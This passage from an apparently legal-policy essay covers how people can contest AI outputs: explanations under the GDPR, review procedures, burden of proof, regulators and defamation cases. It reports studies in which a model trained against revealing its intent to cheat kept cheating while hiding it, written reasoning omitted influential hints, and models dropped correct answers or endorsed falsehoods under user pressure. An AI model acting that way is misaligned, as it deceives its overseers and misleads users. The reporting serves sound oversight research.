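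This argument exposes a weakness in the Dun & Bradstreet standard. The judges thought it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. A company could therefore satisfy the duty to explain and still give someone no ground for reversal. Two other rights help. People can demand the data a company holds about them, a right that Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, treats as distinct from the right to an explanation. They can also express their point of view under Article 22(3). Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably goes further and already entitles people to test alternative inputs and to learn how uncertain the decision was. No court has confirmed such a broad reading.

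They acknowledge that lenders would have to train extra models, expose some proprietary information and deal with whatever evidence people send in. They answer that a company that can't support a contest perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. That is persuasive for loans and jobs. Where less is at stake, correcting the file and considering new evidence would be enough, since both cost far less than training 20 models.

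The scheme holds decision-makers to their own principles, but a larger gap is that it deliberately sets discrimination aside. Suppose the applicant's rank improves whenever she swaps her surname for a more common one. Under the scheme, this might show only that there is an error somewhere nearby. In discrimination law, the surname's influence can itself be the wrong, even if a fair ranking would also have placed her below fifth. Testing altered inputs is therefore more valuable to her than the theory suggests.

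### A model's account of its own output

A landlord who doesn't know why the model ranked someone 31st may ask it. The model will give a fluent answer, but it generates that answer after the ranking, and nothing ensures that the answer matches the computation that produced the ranking. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a better source because it can influence the result, but it can still leave things out.

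Researchers test such accounts by changing something that affects the output and checking whether the account mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

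Those models are now old, but Arunkumar's survey of later research is not much more encouraging. It cites Matton and colleagues (2025), who showed that the concepts a model names can differ from those that influenced its output. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the reasons models give are mostly not enough to explain the output. Models are also often wrong about what would have changed their decisions, though Kalyvas and colleagues (2026) found that larger models do better.

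Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intention. They therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

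The result creates a problem for contests. If reviewers ruled against companies whenever a model's reasoning contained something objectionable, companies would have a motive to train models to leave such passages out. The landlord's model might keep marking down people with foreign surnames but stop mentioning the surnames.

Reviewers should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead to investigate. If it comments on the applicant's surname, the reviewer should swap the surname and rerun the ranking. She should run the same test if she has other grounds for suspicion, since the absence of such a comment does not rule out discrimination.

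People can also misstate their reasons. A loan officer can give a respectable reason for a refusal that came from prejudice, and the law generally doesn't examine the officer's private motives. The officer's reason is still worth having because the bank has to stand by it. A customer can check it against the bank's policy and complain when the bank treats the next customer differently. Nobody has to stand by a chatbot's stated reason until a responsible person adopts it.

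That suggests a model may draft a justification, but an explanation should come from logs, instructions and tests. A justification is sound if its facts are true and its rule applies, whoever wrote it, whereas an explanation has to describe what really happened.

### The reasons owed for each class of output

Reasons should match what the person can dispute, so the five classes of output call for different ones.

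For a decision about a person, the deployer should disclose how much weight it gave the output. A letting agency that rejects a rental applicant should say, for example, "The model ranked 40 applications and we read only the first five," so that she knows the ranking eliminated her. "We used AI to assist our assessment" would not give her that information. The agency should also disclose how often its choices depart from the ranking, because its own description of how it uses the ranking may be too favorable.

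The agency should also state its criteria, the facts about the applicant that it relied on, and every ground that would have been enough on its own for refusal. Before claiming that her income was decisive, it should test this by changing the income and rerunning the ranking. If it can't find out why the model placed her 31st, it should reassess her application without the ranking and give its own reasons, because a poor understanding of the tool shouldn't reduce the explanation it owes her.

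The company should produce the sources for a factual claim. Dana needs to know whether anything supports the model's claim that she is a thief, and an account of token probabilities would explain only how the model came to make it. If the model searched the web, the company should identify the pages it read, so that she can check whether a page confused her with someone else or the model misread one. If the model relied only on its training, the company usually cannot name a source and should admit that.

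After the complaint, the company might look for evidence to support the statement. A genuine court record about Dana could justify it, even though the record played no part in producing the answer. The company must make clear that it found the record later, and it must not simply ask the model for references, because the model may invent those too. If the company finds nothing, it should treat the accusation as unsupported rather than require Dana to prove that she never stole anything.

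When a model refuses a request, the company should identify the rule it applied. The nurse who asked about painkillers needs to know whether the company forbids all questions about dangerous doses or only those that suggest an intention to self-harm. She can then argue that her question falls outside the rule, or that the rule is too broad for health care workers. The company should also tell her whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer, since the two need different corrections. If no written rule exists, a reviewer should look for a published principle that supports the refusal. If there is none, the refusal is unjustified and the nurse should get her answer.

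Full disclosure carries a risk here that it doesn't carry for benefits. Arunkumar notes that giving every reason for denying access to a computer system can help an attacker probe it, and the same is true of a filter against weapons instructions. So the company should name the rule but may show the words or signals that triggered the filter only to an independent reviewer. It should normally also tell a suspended user which conversations broke the rule. This reveals little new to her, since she wrote her side of them.

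When someone contests advice as wrong, the company should name the standard the answer should have met, such as official guidance on stopping a medicine, and say whether the answer met it. If it didn't, the man who stopped taking his prescribed medication needs to be told that more than he needs a theory of why the model erred. The company should also disclose any source the model used, in case the mistake came from there.

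When content harms a group, giving a reason for a single story would be of little use. The developer should publish what it intends the model to do when a prompt leaves a character's background open, along with results from a large sample of stories. A Roma association could then argue that the results don't match the policy, or that the policy is unfair.

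## Reviewing a contest inside the company

A user who spots a mistake in a chatbot's answer can say so in the chat. The chatbot replies within seconds, often with an apology and a different answer. That may be all the user wanted, but it isn't a review, because nobody with authority has looked at the complaint. The model has generated more text from a conversation that now contains an objection, and an objection changes which words are likely to come next whether or not it is justified.

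Suppose Dana's neighbour tells the chatbot that Dana never stole anything, and it apologises and withdraws the accusation. The correction exists only in that chat, and perhaps in the memories the service saves for that user. The model's parameters stay the same, so it will accuse Dana of theft as often as before when other users ask about her. The company may later train a model on the conversation, but nothing ensures that the training will remove the accusation.

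### How models respond to an objection

Researchers test this by asking models questions with known answers and then disagreeing. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply gives the model any new information about the problem.

| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
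|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

When told "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed right answers to wrong ones 93 times and wrong answers to right ones only 11 times. A user who sees the answer change therefore can't conclude that the first one was wrong. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because a right answer can change to any of many wrong ones, but a wrong answer is corrected only if it changes to the right one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which two small models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback and corrected 12.5%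 and 14.0% of their wrong ones. Rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed only 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false pressure changed 15% to 34%.

Some models give way much less often. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on problems about the forces in a truss. A simulated student handed in a correct solution and insisted it was wrong, citing friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50% of cases. The best models almost never gave way to a single message, but each problem had an exact answer that they could work out again, which a model can't do for a question like why Dana left the pharmacy.

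Models become more likely to accept a false claim the longer a user argues for it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 questions that rested on a false assumption. One model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. Four commercial models adopted the false claim in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25, depending on the model. These figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model failed to correct the assumption at the start. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect a car's metal, not its weight. It conceded on the twelfth turn, although it described agreeing as a lie in its written reasoning. A neighbour who wanted to believe the worst of Dana could probably get a chatbot to confirm it by continuing to argue.

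Models can also repeat a mistake however often the user objects. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 wrong answers that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had given twice. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Correcting a chatbot in the chat therefore works best for people who already know the answer.

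### What companies offer now

Outside the chat, users typically have three options: a feedback button, a report form and, if the company restricts their account, an appeal.

The button sends the company a rating and does not promise a decision. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood on 6 November 2025, and found that Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on any conversation a user rated, even if the user had opted out of training. Someone who clicked the button to complain about a false accusation could therefore be allowing Anthropic to train on the chat that contained it.

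Users can give more detail in report forms, but OpenAI answered only one of 20 reports in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. Account appeals come closest to a review. Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) offered human intervention in decisions to suspend or terminate an account. None of the six explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination, so a suspended user would struggle to argue that the penalty was too harsh.

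The terms also made users solely responsible for the models' outputs, including towards other people, while the companies accepted no liability for them. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot control an output that also depends on the model and on hidden instructions. Dana never agreed to these terms, so they cannot limit her claims, but a company could cite the terms to tell her to take her complaint to the neighbour.

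The study covered only documents that form part of the contract, so companies may offer more on their help pages than it found. But a company can withdraw such an offer more easily than a contractual promise, and a user has less chance of enforcing it.

### A right to reach a person is not a right to review

Some legislators have responded to frustration with chatbots by giving customers a right to reach a human. California's governor signed one such law, AB 1609, in September 2026. Large businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law starts on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

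The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) analyses the bill's 25 June version, which applied to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only public prosecutors could enforce it. Its definition of services excluded those with a free option, which could leave out most popular chatbots. The bill also exempted credit bureaus, such as the one that confused Dana with another woman.

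A Californian misled by an airline's chatbot about a fare, as Jake Moffatt was, could use this right to speak to an employee. But the June version neither required the employee to reconsider what the chatbot had said nor gave the employee the power to honour it. Dana would have no right to a call, because she isn't a customer.

The European right is narrower still. According to the European Parliament's summary, Directive 2023/2673 lets consumers who deal with a chatbot or automated adviser when buying financial services at a distance request human intervention, so that they better understand how the contract would affect their finances. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026, though Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* notes that the pace has varied. In July, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) described forthcoming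 Irish rules as a right for shoppers in general. If those rules implement this directive, as seems likely, the right will not cover most purchases.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* mentions alongside this right, goes further. If a lender assesses a borrower's creditworthiness automatically, the borrower can obtain an explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision, which a person at the lender must then carry out.

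### What an adequate review needs

Abiri argues that people should get an impartial second review, with published timelines, access for the reviewers, and remedies that can correct the rules as well as the individual outcome. To do this, a company has to decide who reviews, what they can change and how fast they must answer.

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original choice. A second moderator can easily examine a suspended account, and a letting agency can give a rejected application to a colleague. A landlord who works alone should reread the application without the ranking, and the applicant should be able to go straight to an outside body. In Dana's case nobody chose the words, but the team that trained the model has an interest in finding that it works well, so her reviewer should report to a different part of the company. The company should not base reviewers' pay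 or targets on how many contests they reject.

The reviewer also needs the full record of the output and the authority to act on it, so a support agent who can only forward complaints can't fill the role. This authority is hard to arrange when one company runs the chatbot and another trained the model. If a local newspaper's chatbot calls Dana a thief, the newspaper can change its instructions to the model or block the topic, but it can't retrain the model. The newspaper could be required to pass her contest to the developer, much as the credit bureau had to pass on her dispute, while remaining responsible for answering her.

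A deadline of about a month, as in credit-report disputes and under the GDPR, would suit most contests over outputs. But if a chatbot's output includes advice to take a dangerous dose, or a claim that a named man murdered his children, the company should respond within a few days and block the output temporarily if it needs longer.

Missing the deadline should also have a consequence. A credit bureau has to delete an entry it can't verify, and a company that fails to check an accusation in time should have to stop repeating it. But it would be reckless to automatically restore the account of someone suspended after asking how to build a bomb. If the company is late in that case, the account should stay closed and the user should be able to take the contest outside the company immediately.

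Finally, the company should answer in writing, identifying the output it reviewed, the evidence it considered, the result and the reasons for it, and where the person can appeal next. The "template-answer" that Arve Hjalmar Holmen received from OpenAI would not have met this standard.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For false statements, dividing the burden as in credit-report disputes works well. Dana should only have to provide the neighbour's screenshot and explain which claim is false, and the company should then have to find support for the accusation.

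Sometimes it will find weak support, such as an anonymous post about a thief at the pharmacy. The reviewer then has to decide how much doubt is enough to stop the model from repeating the claim. Let $q$ be the probability that the statement is false, $L$ the harm of leaving a false statement in place, and $R$ the harm of removing a true one. Removal does less expected harm when

$$qL > (1-q)R, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{R}{L+R}.$$

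If leaving a false accusation against a private person does four times as much harm as suppressing a true one, the reviewer should remove an accusation that has at least a 20% chance of being false, even if it is probably true. For a claim that a minister took bribes, voters lose more if the company suppresses a true claim than if it leaves a false one. If suppression does twice as much harm, the reviewer should be at least 67% sure that the claim is false before removing it. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a company could publish a threshold for each type of claim so that individual reviewers don't invent their own.

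The burden of proof differs for other outputs. A landlord who chose to rank tenants with a chatbot should have to show that the facts behind his rejection of a tenant are right. When a model refuses to answer, the company should have to show that a rule covers the request, because it wrote the rule. The nurse should then have to support any claim to special treatment, such as access to information the company gives only to medical staff, because otherwise anyone could get it by claiming to be a nurse.

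Some people will contest statements that they know are true. A convicted fraudster has a strong reason to do so, and the procedure favours him because nobody at the review represents the customers who might want to read about the conviction. So the reviewer should search for evidence against him even if his account sounds plausible. If reliable evidence supports the statement, the contest should normally fail.

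The company should still remove or change some true statements. It should remove those that disclose private information, such as a hidden home address or a conviction that the law treats as spent. A true statement can also mislead by omission. If the police charged Dana with theft and a court acquitted her, "charged with theft" is accurate but very unfair. The reviewer should have the model add the acquittal or leave out the charge.

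The company can also ask everyone who files a contest to declare that their account is accurate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. Chatbot companies could use the same rule, but they should be careful not to mistake persistence for abuse. A woman whose name a model keeps linking to a crime may have to complain many times.

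### Human and automated reviewers

Participants in a 2022 study by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, *What's the Appeal?*, chose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick outcome, and they judged human review with participation the fairest.

Other experiments suggest that having a human involved is not enough to make a procedure seem fair. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) presented 267 people with scenarios about loan applications. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the study found no evidence that human oversight did. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation. None made the decision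 seem fairer or more accountable than offering no appeal. Participants often objected to the moderation system as a whole, which an appeal over one post could not change.

These studies measure impressions of mostly hypothetical cases, and a procedure that feels fair can still reach the wrong result. A human reviewer may simply approve the machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Checking a ranking of tenants is a different task, but letting agents have less training than radiologists and probably less time for each case.

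A reviewer should therefore form a view before seeing the model's output. The agent's colleague can read the rental application without the ranking and write down a provisional decision. The company can also slip contests with known answers into the queue and count how many mistakes each reviewer catches.

An automated reviewer would be cheaper, but people could talk it into the wrong decision. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models coherent arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions they had just answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so newer models that reason first may do better. Still, a fraudster could use another chatbot to write a persuasive argument.

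Automated checks can do better when the question is neutral. In Apostolakis and colleagues' tests, all 13 models caught at least 90% of the planted errors when the simulated student simply asked whether flawed work was correct. Relevant evidence also helps. Tran found that a retrieved sentence containing the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one without it repaired at most 12%. A company that uses a model to check Dana's contest should therefore give it the disputed claim and the available sources, but not her plea or the company's defence. A person should still decide whenever a serious accusation or someone's home is at stake.

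### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company receives 100,000 contests a month and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each. The reviews would take about 33,333 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for casework after meetings, training and leave, the company needs about 278 reviewers. At a hypothetical $60 an hour for casework, they would cost about $2 million a month.

Hiring slightly too few people causes large delays. With 250 reviewers, 90% of the staff it needs, the company would close 90,000 contests a month and the backlog would grow by 10,000 a month. After nine months, 90,000 people would be waiting. Each new contest would then take a month to reach a reviewer, and the company would start to miss a 30-day deadline.

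One way to save time is to sort contests by severity:

| Type of contest | Number a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, such as an accusation of a crime | 5,000 | 60 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | 25,000 | 20 | 8,333 |
| Minor, such as a wrong date | 70,000 | 5 | 5,833 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 19,167 |

The company now needs 160 reviewers and can spend three times as long on the severe contests. But the sorter may misjudge which contests are severe. If 2% of the contests it puts in the minor group are severe, 1,400 people a month get five minutes of review when they needed an hour. People who write badly or in a less common language are especially likely to be among them, because the sorter relies only on their description of the problem.

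An automated sorter adds its own mistakes. When Tang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether a model had given way, it agreed with a person on 88 of the 100 replies that the person also labelled. That is good enough for comparing models in a study, but a sorter that disagreed with people equally often would put 12,000 of every 100,000 contests in the wrong group.

AI can save even more time if it prepares the cases. If it finds the logged conversation, searches for sources and drafts an answer, the time per contest might fall from 20 minutes to eight. The company would then need 111 reviewers without any sorting. But if 30,000 of the contests are justified and the AI wrongly recommends rejecting 10% of those, reviewers have 3,000 mistakes to catch. If they catch 80%, 600 people still get the wrong result. If they defer to the AI's recommendations and catch only 20%, 2,400 people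 do.

The company can keep much of the saving by letting AI collect the evidence but not recommend a result. It should also fully review a random sample of minor contests each month. Reviewing 500 at 20 minutes each takes 167 hours, which is the monthly work of between one and two reviewers. If 2% of the contests sorted as minor are really severe, the sample should include about ten of them, and the company would learn that it needs to improve its sorting.

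## Taking a contest to a regulator, court or dispute body

If a company rejects a contest or never answers it, the person needs someone outside the company who can make it act. Europeans can turn to a data protection regulator, a court or, for disputes with social media platforms, an independent body under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

| | Data protection regulator | Court | DSA dispute body |
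|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The person described, or a non-profit acting for them | A person or company that the output harms | A user whose post or account a platform restricted, or someone whose notice it rejected |
| Cost | Free | Court and lawyers' fees, which the losing side pays in Germany | Free or a nominal fee |
| Time | No decision after 20 months on one ChatGPT complaint | One to four months for recent German interim orders; about two years for one American judgment | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases |
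| What the person must show | Inaccurate or unlawfully processed personal data | A false, damaging statement; in the US, usually also fault | That the platform misapplied the law or its own terms |
| What it can order | Correction, deletion, a ban on processing, a fine | An order to stop, or damages | Nothing binding |

### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

The privacy group noyb has asked regulators to act on two false statements by ChatGPT. One was a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT repeatedly gave for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. When Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, the company replied that it couldn't. It could filter prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). In April 2024 noyb asked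 the Austrian regulator to make OpenAI comply with the GDPR, give Schrems the data it held on him, and pay a fine.

The complaint then took almost nine months to reach the right office. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator first tried to broker a settlement. In September 2024 it concluded that the case was not Austria's alone, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit. The log has no later entry and still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

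In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen over the invented murders. It asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model, and to consider fining the company. This case also moved to Ireland within about three months. In November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. That change has so far helped him more than the complaint has. But noyb argues that the false information may remain in the model, and that OpenAI cannot escape its duty of accuracy with a notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes". The Irish regulator has yet to rule on either point.

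It also has to decide whether the GDPR covers invented statements. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that a made-up statement counts as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. ChatGPT's statements about Holmen should pass that test, because they mixed invented murders with real details of his life. The statement about Dana should pass too if her neighbour asked a plain question, but not if the neighbour asked for a crime story.

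### Why a court annulled Italy's fine

In November 2024, Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to report a data breach properly and lacked age checks. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision.

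The judges did not examine whether OpenAI had done any of this, because they considered only the first of its ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction (ADVANT Nctm, *WHY DID THE COURT OF ROME ANNUL THE DATA PROTECTION AUTHORITY’S ORDER*, 2026). OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, about nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then, and it sent the Irish regulator only the material on continuing ones. The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland, whether or not the infringements had ended.

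ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that the regulator can, because its authority over OpenAI comes from an establishment that did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. If that is right, a company could launch a product without an EU office, open one once regulators begin to investigate, and leave no one able to act on its early conduct. This gap matters less to someone like Dana, because a model that still calls her a thief is still processing inaccurate data about her, and the lead regulator can act on that.

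### What regulators have achieved without a lasting fine

The Italian fine was the only final enforcement decision by a European regulator over the launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But regulators have changed products by other means. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and output filters. The Irish regulator also took X to the High Court over the training of its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to permanently stop training it on EU users' posts.

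These interventions concerned companies' general practices, which a regulator can negotiate without deciding what is true about anyone. None of them corrected a statement about a named person. Much of this work happens before a product launches. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary talks with developers, which the Irish regulator keeps separate from complaints and formal inquiries. According to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026), the regulator says these talks have significantly improved compliance. On 4 December 2026, the Commission announced further talks with technology companies about AI agents and model training.

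Such talks may prevent more false statements than any single complaint could. But Holmen is not a party to them, and they produce no decision he could appeal. Individual complaints also compete with a growing number of others for the regulator's attention. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that more people are complaining now that chatbots can write their submissions, and that the commissioners have asked for short ones.

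### American defamation cases

In the United States, people have mostly gone to court. By mid-November 2026, none of the main cases had ended in a judgment against an AI company, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview.

The fullest ruling is *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group as its treasurer. Walters had never held that post, and the lawsuit accused him of nothing of the kind. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds:

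- Riehl did not believe the answer, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT's warnings about errors counted in OpenAI's favour here.
- Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent.
- He had not shown that the answer harmed him.

Dana could overcome the first ground if her neighbour believed the accusation, but the others would be difficult. To prove harm, she would have to find someone who read the answer and treated her worse because of it. To prove negligence, she would need evidence about how the developer builds and tests its model. A clear written notice would help, because it is harder for a company to argue that it took reasonable care if it keeps repeating a claim after someone has shown it to be false.

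Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success, though not yet a judgment. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and false answers. Starbuck runs social media campaigns against large companies, so he had much more to bargain with than a private person like Dana.

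Starbuck then sued Google over answers that allegedly accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and argued for his execution. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, but she has not decided whether Google is liable. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the questions specific to AI for later.

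Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He claims that Google deliberately biased its model against him, and that the chatbot generated statements to that effect. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this "sensational" theory. The judge would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence, though, and training records or ignored complaints would be much stronger.

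Businesses may find it easier to prove harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI summary in its search results that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it. No court has yet ruled on whether the summary was defamatory.

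Some cases go no further than the threat of a lawsuit. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery in a scandal he had exposed. He gave the company 28 days to correct the claim but never sued.

Fault is less of an obstacle in English law, which does not require intention for libel. But Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, found no British ruling on whether a language model's provider counts as a publisher. In 2009 an English judge held that Google did not publish the text snippets in its search results, partly because software had produced them without human review. Binns and Edwards doubt that this reasoning still holds, because companies design and tune their software for particular purposes. They also think libel law in general is limited because it concentrates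 on compensating people for past statements rather than preventing new ones.

### German rulings on AI answers

German courts have been much quicker to order companies to stop. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The case involved two affiliated publishers. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search confidently accused them of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and changing names to avoid detection. The overview had confused them with other companies, and the first source it listed did not mention them.

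LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement. The judges reasoned that Google had done more than list other people's pages, because its software had combined them into claims that none of the pages made. The publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages, because the owners had written nothing false about the publishers, so nobody would be responsible if Google were not. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the theory of liability unusual, even though the falsehood was ordinary.

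The judgment also deals with several points on which Walters lost:

- **Fault and harm.** The publishers did not have to prove negligence or a lost sale. It was enough that the accusations could seriously damage their business reputation.
- **Truth.** For damaging factual claims, Google had to produce evidence that they were true. Anonymous customer reviews were not enough.
- **Notice.** The judges left open whether a company must check an answer only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Google had told them that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they used. They then filled in its online form, and about three weeks after their first letter it asked for more information. After a complaint, the judges added, a company has to check more than the obvious cases.
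- **Disclaimers.** Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. If users had to check every link themselves, the overview would be of little use.

Google also pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared. The judges still saw a risk that it would return, because Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if it did. That rule is sensible for a system whose answers vary. Each breach of the court's order can cost Google up to €250,000. The order is interim, and Google told Xpert.Digital in June that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

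A court in Aachen followed the same reasoning in September. A doctor learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text, attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google the same day, but it declined to act, and a lawyer's letter also failed. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court barred three versions of the text less than four weeks after the colleague's tip and accepted the doctor's sworn statement as evidence that they were false.

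The Aachen judges said that Google could easily have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a poor test because chatbots so easily agree with false objections. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges suggested, is much better.

German courts have also considered cases about standalone chatbots. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from letting Grok repeat a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded.

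A German-style injunction is the best way outside the company to contest a false statement. The claimant doesn't have to find out who read the answer or how the company trained its model, and the order applies to future answers. But these claimants all had lawyers and knew what the AI had written about them. An AI search summary is also much easier to check than an answer from a model that used no sources, and higher courts have not yet decided how far the reasoning extends.

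### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Most contests are too small to justify a lawsuit, and the DSA offers a cheaper route. When an online platform removes a post, suspends an account or rejects a notice about illegal content, the person affected can first complain to the platform for free. If that fails, Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body of their choice that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays the body's fee, whoever wins. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court.

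The European Commission has reported that dispute bodies overturned about half of the decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok content in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. A body can also report a high rate without reviewing much content if it finds for the user whenever a platform withholds the disputed content.

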